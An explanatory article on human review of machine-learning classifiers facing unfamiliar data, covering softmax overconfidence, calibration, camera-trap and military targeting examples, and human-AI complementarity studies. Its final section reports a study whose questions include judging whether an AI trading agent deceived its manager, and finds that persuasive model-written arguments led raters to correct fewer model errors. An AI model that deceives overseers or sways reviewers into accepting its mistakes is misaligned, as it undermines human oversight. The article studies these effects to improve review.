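# Human review of machine learning classifiers on unfamiliar data: how people correct model errors, and how reliable they are

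## What happens when a classifier meets unfamiliar data, and what a person can do about it

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, usually with a probability for each. Ecologists use classifiers to identify animals in photographs, and hospitals use them to sort scans. Developers train a classifier on many labelled examples, adjusting it until its labels match the labels provided. When it later receives inputs unlike any of those examples, it often labels them wrongly with high confidence. A common remedy is human review, in which people check the classifier's output, override it, or replace it with their own answer. Anyone who does this counts as a reviewer, whether an expert, a paid analyst or a volunteer.

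How a reviewer can help depends on why the label is wrong, and the confidence percentage beside the label is little help in identifying the reason.

### How a raccoon becomes a fox

Ecologists leave motion-triggered cameras, called camera traps, in the woods for months and collect more pictures than they can look at. A simple classifier for these pictures might have three classes: deer, fox and boar. Real ones have more. DeepFaune, a French research collaboration, offers free software for recognising European wildlife that has 43 classes, including "empty" and "human".

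The model converts the pixels into a row of numbers, called features, which describe shapes and textures in the picture. It also has a row of weights for each class, set during training. For each class, the model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products to get a score, which can be positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

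Now a raccoon walks past the camera. Suppose the scores come out at 4 for fox, 1 for deer and 0 for boar. Then

P(fox) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1) ≈ 0.94

and the same division gives about 5% for deer and 2% for boar. The ecologist's screen shows "fox, 94%".

The model's probabilities for deer, fox and boar sum to one whatever is in the picture. It can't assign a probability to "raccoon" because it has no row of weights for that class, and it would still divide the total among the same three classes for a photograph of a teapot. The 94% is the probability the model gives to fox, assuming the animal is a deer, a fox or a boar.

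Softmax also discards how high the scores are overall, which a reviewer would like to know. It depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 5 from each of them (fox −1, deer −4, boar −5) still gives fox 94%, even though every score is now low. In *Revisiting Unknowns*, Zong, Chi and colleagues (2026) attribute much of classifiers' overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs to this property. They use a variant that adds a constant to each exponential before dividing. With a constant of 1, the first set of raccoon scores gives fox 91% and the second gives 40%, so the weaker evidence now lowers the confidence. The variant doesn't help if the raccoon's pointed muzzle and bushy tail give it a high fox score, as they might.

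A map in the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows the same thing geometrically. It plots a three-class softmax model over two features, with straight lines dividing the classes and probabilities that add up to one at every point. The lines extend beyond the training examples, so the model still assigns a class to an input far from all of them. The probability of that class tends to rise with distance from the line, even though the model saw no training examples in that region.

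### What the 94% is worth

By convention, the largest probability is called the model's confidence. The word misleads people, and researchers have complained about it for years. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) reprints a list of their warnings, several about inputs far from the training data.

A model's confidence figures can be believed if it is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 30% confidence are right 30% of the time. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) argues that a model's outputs can be called probabilities only if its calibration error is low, and that passing them through softmax is not enough. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains that this error is measured by sorting the answers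 into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averaging the gaps, with more weight given to bins that contain more answers.

Calibration is measured over a set of inputs, and it can fail when the set changes. Suppose the three-class model labels 1,000 ordinary photographs at 94% confidence and gets 940 right, which is perfect calibration. If it then labels 100 photographs of raccoons as foxes, also at 94% confidence, its accuracy at that confidence drops to 940 in 1,100, or about 85%, and its accuracy on the raccoons is zero. The reviewer sees 94% in every case. A reviewer who has learned how far to trust that figure at one site has no particular reason to trust it as much at the next.

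### A strange-looking boar and a missing raccoon

An unfamiliar input, which the technical literature calls out-of-distribution, is one that differs in kind from the training data. An input can be unfamiliar in two ways, and each needs a different fix.

Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the classes stay the same, so the correct label is still one the model can give. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a model trained on pictures of a city that starts to fail once there is snow on the ground. When an input belongs to a new class, every label the model can give is wrong. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car whose vision system learned to recognise cars by day. Driving at night is covariate shift, while a bicycle is a new class.

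A classifier should still label the snowy boar correctly, and for that reason *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting new classes, even counts such inputs as in-distribution. For an input from a new class, the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) holds that the model should make no prediction. "Out-of-distribution" can refer to either case, so readers have to check which meaning each paper uses.

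Whether an unfamiliar animal is an unusual member of a known class or belongs to a new one depends on the model's list of classes as much as on the animal. For example, a model trained only on red deer and roe deer may be given a photograph of a fallow deer. The fallow deer is an odd-looking member of a known class if the list has the single entry "deer", but it belongs to a new class if "red deer" and "roe deer" are separate entries.

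A reviewer can correct the model's answer for the snowy boar by choosing "boar" from the existing list. Adding that picture to the training data can then teach the model that boars sometimes come with snow. The raccoon has no correct label on the list, so a reviewer whose form offers only deer, fox and boar has to pick a false one. If the reviewer picks "fox" and that answer goes back into training, it teaches the model that raccoons are foxes. The form therefore needs a "none of these" option. In *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2024), annotators choose either a label from the list or "none of these". The labelled pictures then help to train the classifier, and the "none of these" pictures help to train a separate detector that flags new classes.

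Choosing "None of these" keeps a false label out of the records, but to count raccoons, someone has to add "raccoon" to the list, which changes the model itself. DeepFaune's developers added beaver, fallow deer, otter and raccoon in October 2024 (*Deepfaune v1.2!*, 2024). Below the release note, a software engineer reports that the new file will not load because it holds 30 rows of 1,024 weights and her model has room for only 26. Each new class needs its own row, and it also needs labelled examples for training. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for British wildlife whose list includes "car", but there were no labelled cars to train it on, so in practice the model will never output "car".

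### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Developers normally judge a classifier on a held-out test set, a portion of the labelled data not used in training. For the British wildlife detector, Fergus and colleagues trained on 80% of their 48,165 labelled animals and objects, used 10% to choose between versions of the model, and tested on the last 10%. They divided the data class by class so that even the rarest class appeared in each portion. But all three portions came from the same pool of sites and cameras, so they label their scores "in-distribution" and leave performance at new sites to future work.

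This kind of test catches a model that has merely memorised its training pictures, but not one that has learned a shortcut that happens to work at those sites. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bird classifier that relies on the water in the background instead of the bird. If nearly all the seabirds in the collection are on water, the same is true in the held-out portion, so the shortcut scores well there but fails on a gull in a car park. Holding back whole sites, or a later season, gives a better idea of how the model performs under covariate shift, though only for the shifts present in those sites or that season.

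Testing is even worse at revealing errors on new classes. Whoever labelled the data used the list of classes, so the test set either contains no raccoons or has them labelled as something else.

Bai and colleagues describe the data that a model receives in use as a mixture of familiar inputs, known classes that look different, and new classes. Overall accuracy is the accuracy on each part weighted by its share, and accuracy on new classes is zero. Suppose, using invented figures, that 75% of pictures are familiar and the model gets 98% of them right, 20% have shifted in appearance and it gets 70% of those right, and 5% show new animals. Overall accuracy is then 0.75 × 98% + 0.20 × 70% + 0.05 × 0%, or 87.5%. The held-out test estimates only the 98%. Nobody knows the shares at the start of a project either, and finding them out is one of the first useful things a reviewer can do.

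### Where to put the person

In the usual picture of review, the model advises and a person makes the final decision. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) call this AI-assisted decision-making in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. The reviewer sees the photograph and the model's answer, "fox, 94%", and accepts or overrides it. This catches the raccoon if the reviewer looks carefully, but automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated answer without enough checking, makes that less certain. In some of the set-ups tabulated in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), the person answers first and adjusts that answer after seeing the model's.

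A second reader labels the case without seeing the model's answer, and someone compares the two labels. The raccoon then shows up as a disagreement. This requires a human label for every picture and a rule for handling disagreements.

Most projects with millions of pictures cannot pay that, and turn to deferral: the model decides the easy cases and passes the rest to a person. DeepFaune's software works this way. The user sets a confidence threshold, and the software marks any picture below it "undefined", for someone to inspect by eye. It is a sensible way to spend scarce attention, and it misses the raccoon. At a threshold of 90%, "fox, 94%" goes straight into the records and the reviewer never sees the picture. Deferral on confidence protects against the errors that the model is unsure about, and errors on unfamiliar inputs are often of the other sort. (There are other signals for picking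 out unfamiliar inputs, with troubles of their own.)

An auditor checks a random sample of all the model's answers, including those with high confidence. If a share *p* of the pictures shows raccoons, a sample of *n* pictures contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With raccoons in 1% of pictures, a sample of 50 includes one about 40% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 95% of the time. The auditor corrects few records directly but learns how often the model is wrong and whether something is missing from the list. Writers on automation often call this supervisor a human "on the loop", while a human "in the loop" handles individual cases. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026) distinguishes the two when it classifies trials.

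Finally, a person can label pictures for retraining. These labels may come too late for this year's survey, but they affect all of the model's later output. If a labeller consistently labels raccoons as foxes, the retrained model will learn the same error, whereas a reviewer who mislabels one raccoon while checking records spoils only that record.

One person often does several of these jobs. An ecologist using DeepFaune inspects the "undefined" pictures for her own survey and can then send them to the developers, who ask for such pictures. It is still useful to know which job she is doing, because what she should see on the screen and the effects of her mistakes depend on it.

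### What the reviewer brings

A reviewer who sees a ringed tail and a black mask and types "raccoon" is using intuition, which here means a quick judgement from experience, pattern recognition or background knowledge, without formal derivation. Chen and colleagues use a similar definition for a radiologist who glances at an X-ray and forms an early opinion. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, adopt Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation calls up something in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. In their account, an expert's hunch does not differ in principle from a small child's ability to tell a dog from a cat without being able to name the cues.

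Kahneman and Klein argue that this kind of recognition requires an environment with reliable cues and enough opportunity to learn them. We expect a person to help only because the raccoon, though unfamiliar to the model, is familiar to anyone who has seen a few. That advantage can disappear when the reviewer doesn't know the animal either. Europe also has raccoon dogs, which have dark face masks too, and a volunteer who has never heard of them may call one a raccoon without hesitation. Kahneman and Klein add that people can't tell a sound intuition from a poor one by how it feels, so a reviewer's certainty needs to be checked against results, just as the model's 94% does.

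Anyone setting up human review first needs evidence that people recognise what models miss, and then needs to measure, on their own cases, whether reviewers would fix more errors than they add. If they would, the next decisions are, in rough order, which cases to send to a person, how to present them so that the reviewer still judges independently, how to combine the reviewer's answer with the model's, and how to teach the model what reviewers have found. Review is hardest to do well when targets are rare, deadlines are short or the decisions are about other people, so it needs separate scrutiny in those settings before anyone relies on it.

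## When people recognise unfamiliar things better than models do

In studies, people sometimes recognise unfamiliar inputs much better than models do, and sometimes no better. Much depends on whether the reviewer has experience, information or possible answers that the model lacks. For example, an ecologist who corrects a classifier's "fox" to "raccoon" has seen raccoons before and can give an answer that isn't on the classifier's list. She may also know something that no photograph shows, such as that a raccoon escaped from a nearby wildlife park last month.

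### Broken legs

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula uses facts such as a professor's age and habits to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then a colleague hears that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would drop the prediction, even without statistics on how often people with broken legs go to the cinema.

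The formula fails because its inputs don't include the broken leg. Adding a variable for broken legs would hardly help, because too few professors in the data had one to estimate the variable's weight. The colleague knows about the leg and understands why it matters. Such causal knowledge lets people handle cases they have never seen. Similarly, someone who knows that snow settles on animals without changing them can recognise a snowy boar without training pictures of one.

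Meehl did not think people should override formulas freely. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reviewed decades of comparisons between clinicians and statistical formulas. They accepted that unusual facts, such as a broken leg, can justify overriding a formula, but found that clinicians see too many such exceptions. Clinicians who could override a formula freely introduced more errors than they corrected. In one study they cite, by Leli and Filskov, a formula used intelligence tests to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction and classified 83% of new cases correctly. On the same data, experienced clinicians were correct in 58% of cases and inexperienced ones in 63%. When the clinicians also saw the formula's result, those figures rose to 75% and 68%, so both groups would have done better to copy it.

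Reviewers can easily override too often when exceptions are rare. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 pictures labelled "fox", of which 10 show raccoons, and spots 9 of the 10. If she also mistakes 2% of the 990 real foxes for raccoons, she corrects 9 errors but introduces about 20, leaving the records worse than before. An override helps only if, in cases like this one, the reviewer is right more often than the model. That is clearly true when she knows a professor has a broken leg, but it may not be when she knows only that he has a slight cold.

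Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that clinicians might do better if they overrode formulas less often, but added that nobody had studied this properly. People make the same complaint about judges who override risk scores.

### Intuition about things nobody has seen

Kahneman and Klein trust intuition when there are reliable cues and people have had enough opportunity to learn them, which requires long practice with prompt and clear feedback. They draw on a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, who classed livestock judges, chess masters and photo interpreters among the professions in which experience produces skill, and clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts among those in which it doesn't. The cues in an aerial photograph are fairly stable, and someone can often check what was on the ground. A judge who rules on bail learns months later, if at all, what the people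 she released did, and never learns what the people she kept in jail would have done.

Nobody can literally meet the second condition for something nobody has seen, but most unfamiliar inputs, like the raccoon, are new only to the model. If an animal is new to the ecologist too, some of her practice still helps, because she may be able to tell that it is not a deer, a fox or a boar without knowing what it is. Her guess at its name deserves much less trust, so the form shouldn't require one when she chooses "none of these".

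Lack of feedback is often the bigger problem in practice. An ecologist who labels ten thousand pictures may never learn which ones she got wrong, and can then go on for years without improving.

AI-generated pictures are a fair test of intuition about new things, because until recently nobody had seen any. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026) tested whether analysts could tell them from real photographs. The analysts were right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In earlier research, members of the public scored about 75% on the larger pool from which the analysts' pictures were drawn, so the analysts' profession gave them no apparent advantage.

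Training raised the analysts' accuracy to about 82%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 2.7 to 15.4 percentage points. On real photographs alone, accuracy rose by about 14 points, though the interval ran from less than 1 point to nearly 28. So before the training, the analysts had been calling many real photographs fake.

### Damaged photographs

Everyday objects are much easier for people because they have had years of practice at recognising things like bicycles. As expected, early experiments found that people recognised such objects much better than models did.

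Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, degraded photographs of 16 kinds of everyday thing in 12 ways, for example by lowering the contrast, blurring them or adding noise. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then clicked on a category. The researchers compared about 83,000 of these answers with those of three networks, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. People's accuracy fell less than the networks' under nearly every kind of degradation.

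The team then trained networks on the damaged pictures. A network trained on one kind of damage beat people on that kind but still did very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not help with uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, even though both look like a grainy photograph to a person. Developers who add a known problem to the training data may therefore see no improvement on the next one.

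Three years later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision*, with 52 models, 90 people and 17 sets of unusual pictures, including sketches and silhouettes. By then the best models beat people on most of the sets. Some of these models had been trained on up to a billion images, compared with about a million for the older networks. People still saw each picture only briefly, so a reviewer with more time could do better.

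The models' errors, however, still fell on different pictures from people's. The researchers measured this with a score called error consistency, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance. Suppose a person and a model are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64% of pictures and both wrong on 4%, so they match on 68%. If they actually match on 84%, the score is

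(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures.

For someone setting up review, whether the reviewer and the model make the same errors can matter more than the gap in their accuracy. If both get the same 20 of 100 pictures wrong, the reviewer can't correct anything. If their errors are unrelated, she is right on about 16 of the model's 20 errors. She is also wrong on about 16 of the 80 pictures that the model got right, so someone still has to work out which answer to accept when they disagree. Geirhos and his colleagues found that models trained on much larger datasets made errors more like people's. If that trend has continued, reviewers have less to catch, because newer models make fewer errors and a larger share of those are errors that people would make too.

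How much of the human advantage remains against current vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, depends on the pictures and the people, so a single figure for human accuracy would not settle it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, criticises researchers' tendency to accept whatever figure an improvised test on some group of people produces. It cites three experiments that found human error rates of 2.5%, 1.51% and 2.37%. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the usual figure is 5.1%, but that was the error rate of one well-practised annotator, and a second got 12% wrong. ImageNet's thousand classes include over a hundred dog breeds, so the error rate partly depends on how well the annotator knows dogs. Anyone who wants to know whether their reviewers would beat a current model should test both on their own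 pictures.

It is also easier to reject a wrong label than to supply the right one. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), people accepted or rejected the labels a ResNet-50 classifier gave to ImageNet photographs. On the 455 trials where the model's confidence was 45% or lower, people were right 85% of the time. The model was wrong on 408 of these trials, so rejecting every label would have been right 90% of the time. Where confidence was above 95%, people were right on about 95% of trials, the same as if they had accepted every label.

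Human review was useful when the model's confidence was between 45% and 95%. Calculated from the study's counts, the model was wrong on 56% of the 837 trials in this range, and people made the right call on about 71%. However, the images were ordinary photographs from a familiar collection, and about half of all the labels were wrong, far more than a working classifier would usually produce. If a model confidently labelled a raccoon "fox", that error would fall in the highest confidence band, where the study had only 27 wrong labels, too few to support much of a conclusion.

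### Young defendants and short biographies

People have an advantage over models in labelling photographs of everyday objects, because the correct label, such as "bear", is whatever people call the object. But people can agree on whether a defendant will turn up for trial and still be wrong, because later events decide the answer. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) distinguish these two kinds of task in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples*.

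Earlier studies of such predictions had mostly found that people with a model's help do better than people alone but worse than the model alone. Liu and colleagues suspected that the tests were stacked against people. Researchers had nearly always split one dataset at random, so the model only ever met familiar cases. Unfamiliar cases should give people more to contribute. The team tried this on three datasets:

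- **Pretrial release:** records of 40,551 US defendants, known as ICPSR. The task was to predict whether a defendant would be rearrested before trial or fail to appear.
- **Reoffending:** 7,214 defendants from COMPAS, a dataset well known from arguments about racial bias. The task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years.
- **Biographies:** 205,360 short biographies from the web. The task was to say whether the person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

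The researchers created unfamiliar cases by keeping part of each dataset out of training. They trained the pretrial model only on defendants aged 25 and over, then tested it on younger ones. They split the reoffending data the same way at age 26. They trained the biography model on texts of at least 281 characters, then tested it on shorter ones. These are all examples of covariate shift, because the possible answers stayed the same. The researchers deliberately chose the dividing lines that reduced the models' performance most, so the size of the drop is not typical.

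For each task, they recruited 1,296 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and gave each person 10 familiar and 10 unfamiliar cases. One of the six groups worked without help. The other five saw predictions and explanations during training, and three of those also had help during the test. The unaided group and the models scored as follows.

| Task | Cases | People alone | Model alone |
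|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | Familiar (25 and over) | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Pretrial release | Unfamiliar (under 25) | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | Familiar (26 and over) | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| Reoffending | Unfamiliar (under 26) | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Biographies | Familiar (longer) | 63.5% | 84.1% |
| Biographies | Unfamiliar (shorter) | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Guessing would give 50% on the defendants and 20% on the biographies.

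On familiar cases, people did worse than the model in all three tasks, whatever help they had. This is consistent with the older studies and a later meta-analysis of human-AI combinations. On unfamiliar defendants, people and the model performed about equally well. Some groups did slightly better than the model, but none by a statistically significant margin. On unfamiliar biographies, every group still did clearly worse than the model. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases in almost every comparison, but no task showed complementarity, where person and model together beat the better of the two alone.

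On the pretrial task, both the model and unaided people did worse on young defendants. The gap between them shrank because the model lost 13.4 points while people lost 5.

On this task, people in all six groups agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones. With only two possible answers, disagreeing with a wrong prediction means being right, so people's correction rate (the share of the model's errors on which the human answer is right) was higher on these unfamiliar cases. In five of the six groups, people also agreed less often with the model's *correct* predictions for young defendants, so some of the improvement came from disagreeing more in general. On the reoffending task, agreement with wrong predictions fell significantly in three of the six groups.

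With the biographies, however, agreement with wrong predictions hardly changed between long and short texts. The gap narrowed because people agreed more often with the model's correct answers on the short ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer texts make people more confident, so they overrule correct answers, while short texts leave them unsure and more willing to follow the model. In earlier interviews with 15 students, people did say they felt more confident about professions than about defendants.

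This can't be the whole explanation, because agreement with correct answers also rose in the group that never saw the model's predictions. That group did better on short biographies (68.4%) than on long ones (63.5%), perhaps because a two-line biography mostly states what the person does. The short biographies were unfamiliar to the model but easier for people, whereas the young defendants were harder for both. A project manager therefore can't predict how well people will do on an input just from knowing that it is unfamiliar to the model.

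The defendant tasks also gave people no chance to spot broken legs. People had the same seven facts as the model, such as age, prior arrests and type of offence, and could not learn that a defendant had just lost his job or moved in with his mother. They could add only their background knowledge, which sometimes misled them. One interviewee thought a drug offence was minor and so predicted, against the model, that the defendant would behave. Another could not see why a violent offence should point towards *keeping* the terms of release, though Liu and colleagues suggest that defendants facing serious consequences may be more careful. Judges might do better because they see more than seven facts and have more experience than online workers, but they too get poor feedback.

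Some groups could change a defendant's details on screen and watch the prediction change. These groups tended to find the help more useful, but they were no more accurate than the other groups.

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, ran a randomised experiment on reliance under covariate shift and found that people relied on the model more for unfamiliar data, where it is weakest, than for familiar data. Warning people that the model might do worse on unfamiliar data reduced this over-reliance, and such a warning is easy to give. Showing them charts of the data and of the model's performance did not seem to help. This result is the opposite of what happened with Liu and colleagues' young defendants, and closer to what they suspected about the short biographies. A person who finds a case strange has reason to distrust both the model and herself, and it isn't obvious in advance which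 distrust will be stronger.

### Tanks in the snow

The best-known field figures comparing people with a model come from Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage and later extended to satellite images. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported on its accuracy in "AI Warfare Is Already Here" (February 2024). In tests, analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

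If both figures come from the same test, they put limits on how much the analysts could help. Out of 100 objects, the model gets 40 wrong and the analysts get 16 wrong. At worst, all 16 of the analysts' errors are among the model's 40, so they correct the other 24, a correction rate of 60%. At best, they correct all 40, but then they are wrong on 16 objects that the model got right. Either way, the human advantage is far bigger than any in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Analysts work with pictures like these as part of their job, and someone can often check later whether the tank was there.

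The model's success rate also depends heavily on location. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, gives rates of 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also had trouble with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A soldier who knows what an explosion does to a tank should be less confused by a missing turret, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg.

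Accounts differ somewhat on which conditions are worst. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that the training data emphasised deserts and that success was lower elsewhere. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as problems, but gives its lowest accuracy figure, below 30%, for desert terrain such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. It is safer to conclude that accuracy can halve in a new setting than to rely on any one number for snow.

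Models can struggle to recognise military targets partly because good pictures of them are scarce. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that developers of self-driving cars can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from every angle, but pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are hard to get. The Air Force algorithm it describes appeared to have a success rate of 90%, but the real rate was about 25%.

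People do not outperform models in every comparison, even in this field. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, describes a raid in which an early Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, although more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at that stage. *Point, click, destroy* has a similar story about a shepherd who walked into view just before a drone strike. The analyst took 40 seconds to notice him, while Maven took less than one second on the same video. But a person in a field is a familiar object, and the analysts had trouble noticing the person, which is a different skill from identifying an unfamiliar object.

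The 84% and 60% figures date from early 2024, and officials were already claiming higher accuracy for the models that spring. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, quote the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran much of Maven, as saying that its models' accuracy could "meet or exceed" human performance. He may have been right about some objects in some places. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, describes dramatic improvement in the software platform since 2024 but gives no accuracy figures. Analysts still check the model's labels. *Point, click, destroy* also reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it was still producing ten false alarms for every square kilometre it assessed.

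Soldiers also helped by telling developers when an algorithm was getting worse, which none of these percentages measure. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed members of the 18th Airborne Corps who had noticed the decline as the weather changed. The algorithm still worked, but they knew how well it had performed before. After they reported the problem, the developers improved its performance across different kinds of weather.

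## Measuring whether review will fix more errors than it adds

A project team can test whether reviewers are likely to help before hiring many of them. The team gives people and the model the same cases, hides the model's answers from the people, and scores both against the ground truth, meaning the answers the team treats as correct. The team also has to compare the answers case by case, because the two accuracy figures don't show whether people and the model fail on the same cases.

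### A table with four cells

Each case falls into one cell of a two-by-two table, depending on whether the person was right and whether the model was. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected the answers for such a table on 3,957 questions, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. The questions ranged from cultural facts to whether an AI assistant was lying.

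| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| **Total** | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The opportunity is the share of all cases in which the human answer would correct a model error. The risk is the share in which it would replace a correct model answer with a wrong one. Dividing the opportunity by the model's error rate gives the correction rate, about 37% (12.7% / 34.7%).

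If the human answer always replaced the model's, accuracy would change by the opportunity minus the risk. Here that is a loss of 2.8 points, the gap between the two accuracy figures. A project needs the whole table because the same gap would appear with an opportunity of 1% and a risk of 3.8%, where people would have almost nothing to contribute.

Now imagine a perfect chooser, who picks the right answer whenever either side has it. This chooser fails only when both are wrong, so accuracy reaches a ceiling of 78.0%. The possible gain follows from adding up cells:

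- ceiling = both right + opportunity + risk
- model's accuracy = both right + risk
- people's accuracy = both right + opportunity

The ceiling is therefore higher than the model's accuracy by the opportunity and higher than the people's accuracy by the risk. Its gain over the more accurate of the two is the smaller of these amounts, which is 12.7 points in this case.

A low risk limits the gain because, if people were never wrong where the model was right, they would be at least as accurate as the model everywhere, and the project could use their answers alone. The model would still save money, but it wouldn't add accuracy.

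In the earlier example of 1,000 pictures labelled "fox", the reviewer caught raccoons in 0.9% of the pictures (the opportunity) and mislabelled foxes in about 2% (the risk). Always choosing correctly between the model's label and the reviewer's would raise accuracy by 0.9 points over the model alone, while always using the reviewer's label would lower it by about 1.1.

The table also shows that people and Sonnet tended to get the same questions wrong. If their errors were independent, the opportunity would be 62.5% × 34.7%, or 21.7%, but it was only 12.7%.

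### Where the figures come from

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. "People" in the table means committees of three, scored on their most common answer. This gives higher accuracy than a lone reviewer would achieve. On the test questions about cultural knowledge, committees were right 71.0% of the time and individuals 60.2%. A project that has only one reviewer per case should use individual answers to fill in its own table.

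The size of the opportunity also depends partly on how the researchers chose the questions. To leave room for improvement, they required a screening model to score below 70% on each dataset. They dropped two otherwise attractive datasets on which models scored about 96%, where even perfect reviewers could correct only about 4% of answers. The raters were not specialists, who might correct more errors. So the 12.7% figure shouldn't be expected to hold elsewhere. The study also tested language models rather than image classifiers, and the researchers did not select questions for being unlike the training data.

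The method is more likely to apply to other projects than the numbers are, and it is more useful when a project fills in a separate table for each kind of case. One of the datasets is about whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. On tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people refused 63 that Sonnet accepted. Of these, 48 were unsafe, so people were right to refuse them, and 15 were safe. People accepted a task that Sonnet refused only three times, and Sonnet was right in two of them. In this narrow setting, a project could do well by following every human refusal, especially if an unsafe action does more harm than an unnecessary refusal.

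A second model costs less than a human reviewer, so it is worth testing in the same way. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was about as accurate as the human committees, but its errors were more like Sonnet's. If a reviewer always picked the correct answer when either model gave it, accuracy on the test questions would be 74.9%, compared with 78% or 79% if either model were paired with people. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

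### Fewer corrections at the same accuracy

Help from a model can leave people's overall accuracy almost unchanged while making them correct fewer of the model's errors. Shi and colleagues gave some raters help from a model. In one version, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument for it. Raters moved towards Sonnet's answers, whether those were right or wrong. Their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got right rose by 7.3 points, but the correction rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%.

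At that correction rate, the opportunity shrinks to about 7.1% and the ceiling drops from 78.0% to about 72.4%. In another version, Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but the correction rate fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

One question concerned a share-trading program that had received insider tips. Its report to its manager disclosed that the tips had influenced the decision, so the correct answer was "not deceptive". All three unaided raters answered correctly, but all three who saw Sonnet's candidates answered "deceptive", with lower average confidence than the unaided raters.

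The researchers collected the aided and unaided answers in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. Differences between the groups could therefore explain some of the fall in corrections. They may not explain all of it, because the correction rate fell by at least 14 points with both kinds of help.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, found a milder version of the problem. On the questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. So the help didn't reduce corrections, but it didn't clearly increase them either.

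### Why the ceiling is hard to reach

In practice, a chooser doesn't know who is right and has to rely on signals such as confidence. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence signals, ways of rescaling those signals, and pairings of people with models. For each, they reported the routing rule that did best on the test data, which inflates the results. Even so, the average was 0.3 points below using the better source alone.

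Some rules helped a little, and the best one beat Sonnet by 1.5 points on the cultural questions. Others hardly chose between answers. One picked Gemini's answer every time, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made. A high ceiling therefore doesn't show that review will work, although a low one is enough to rule it out.

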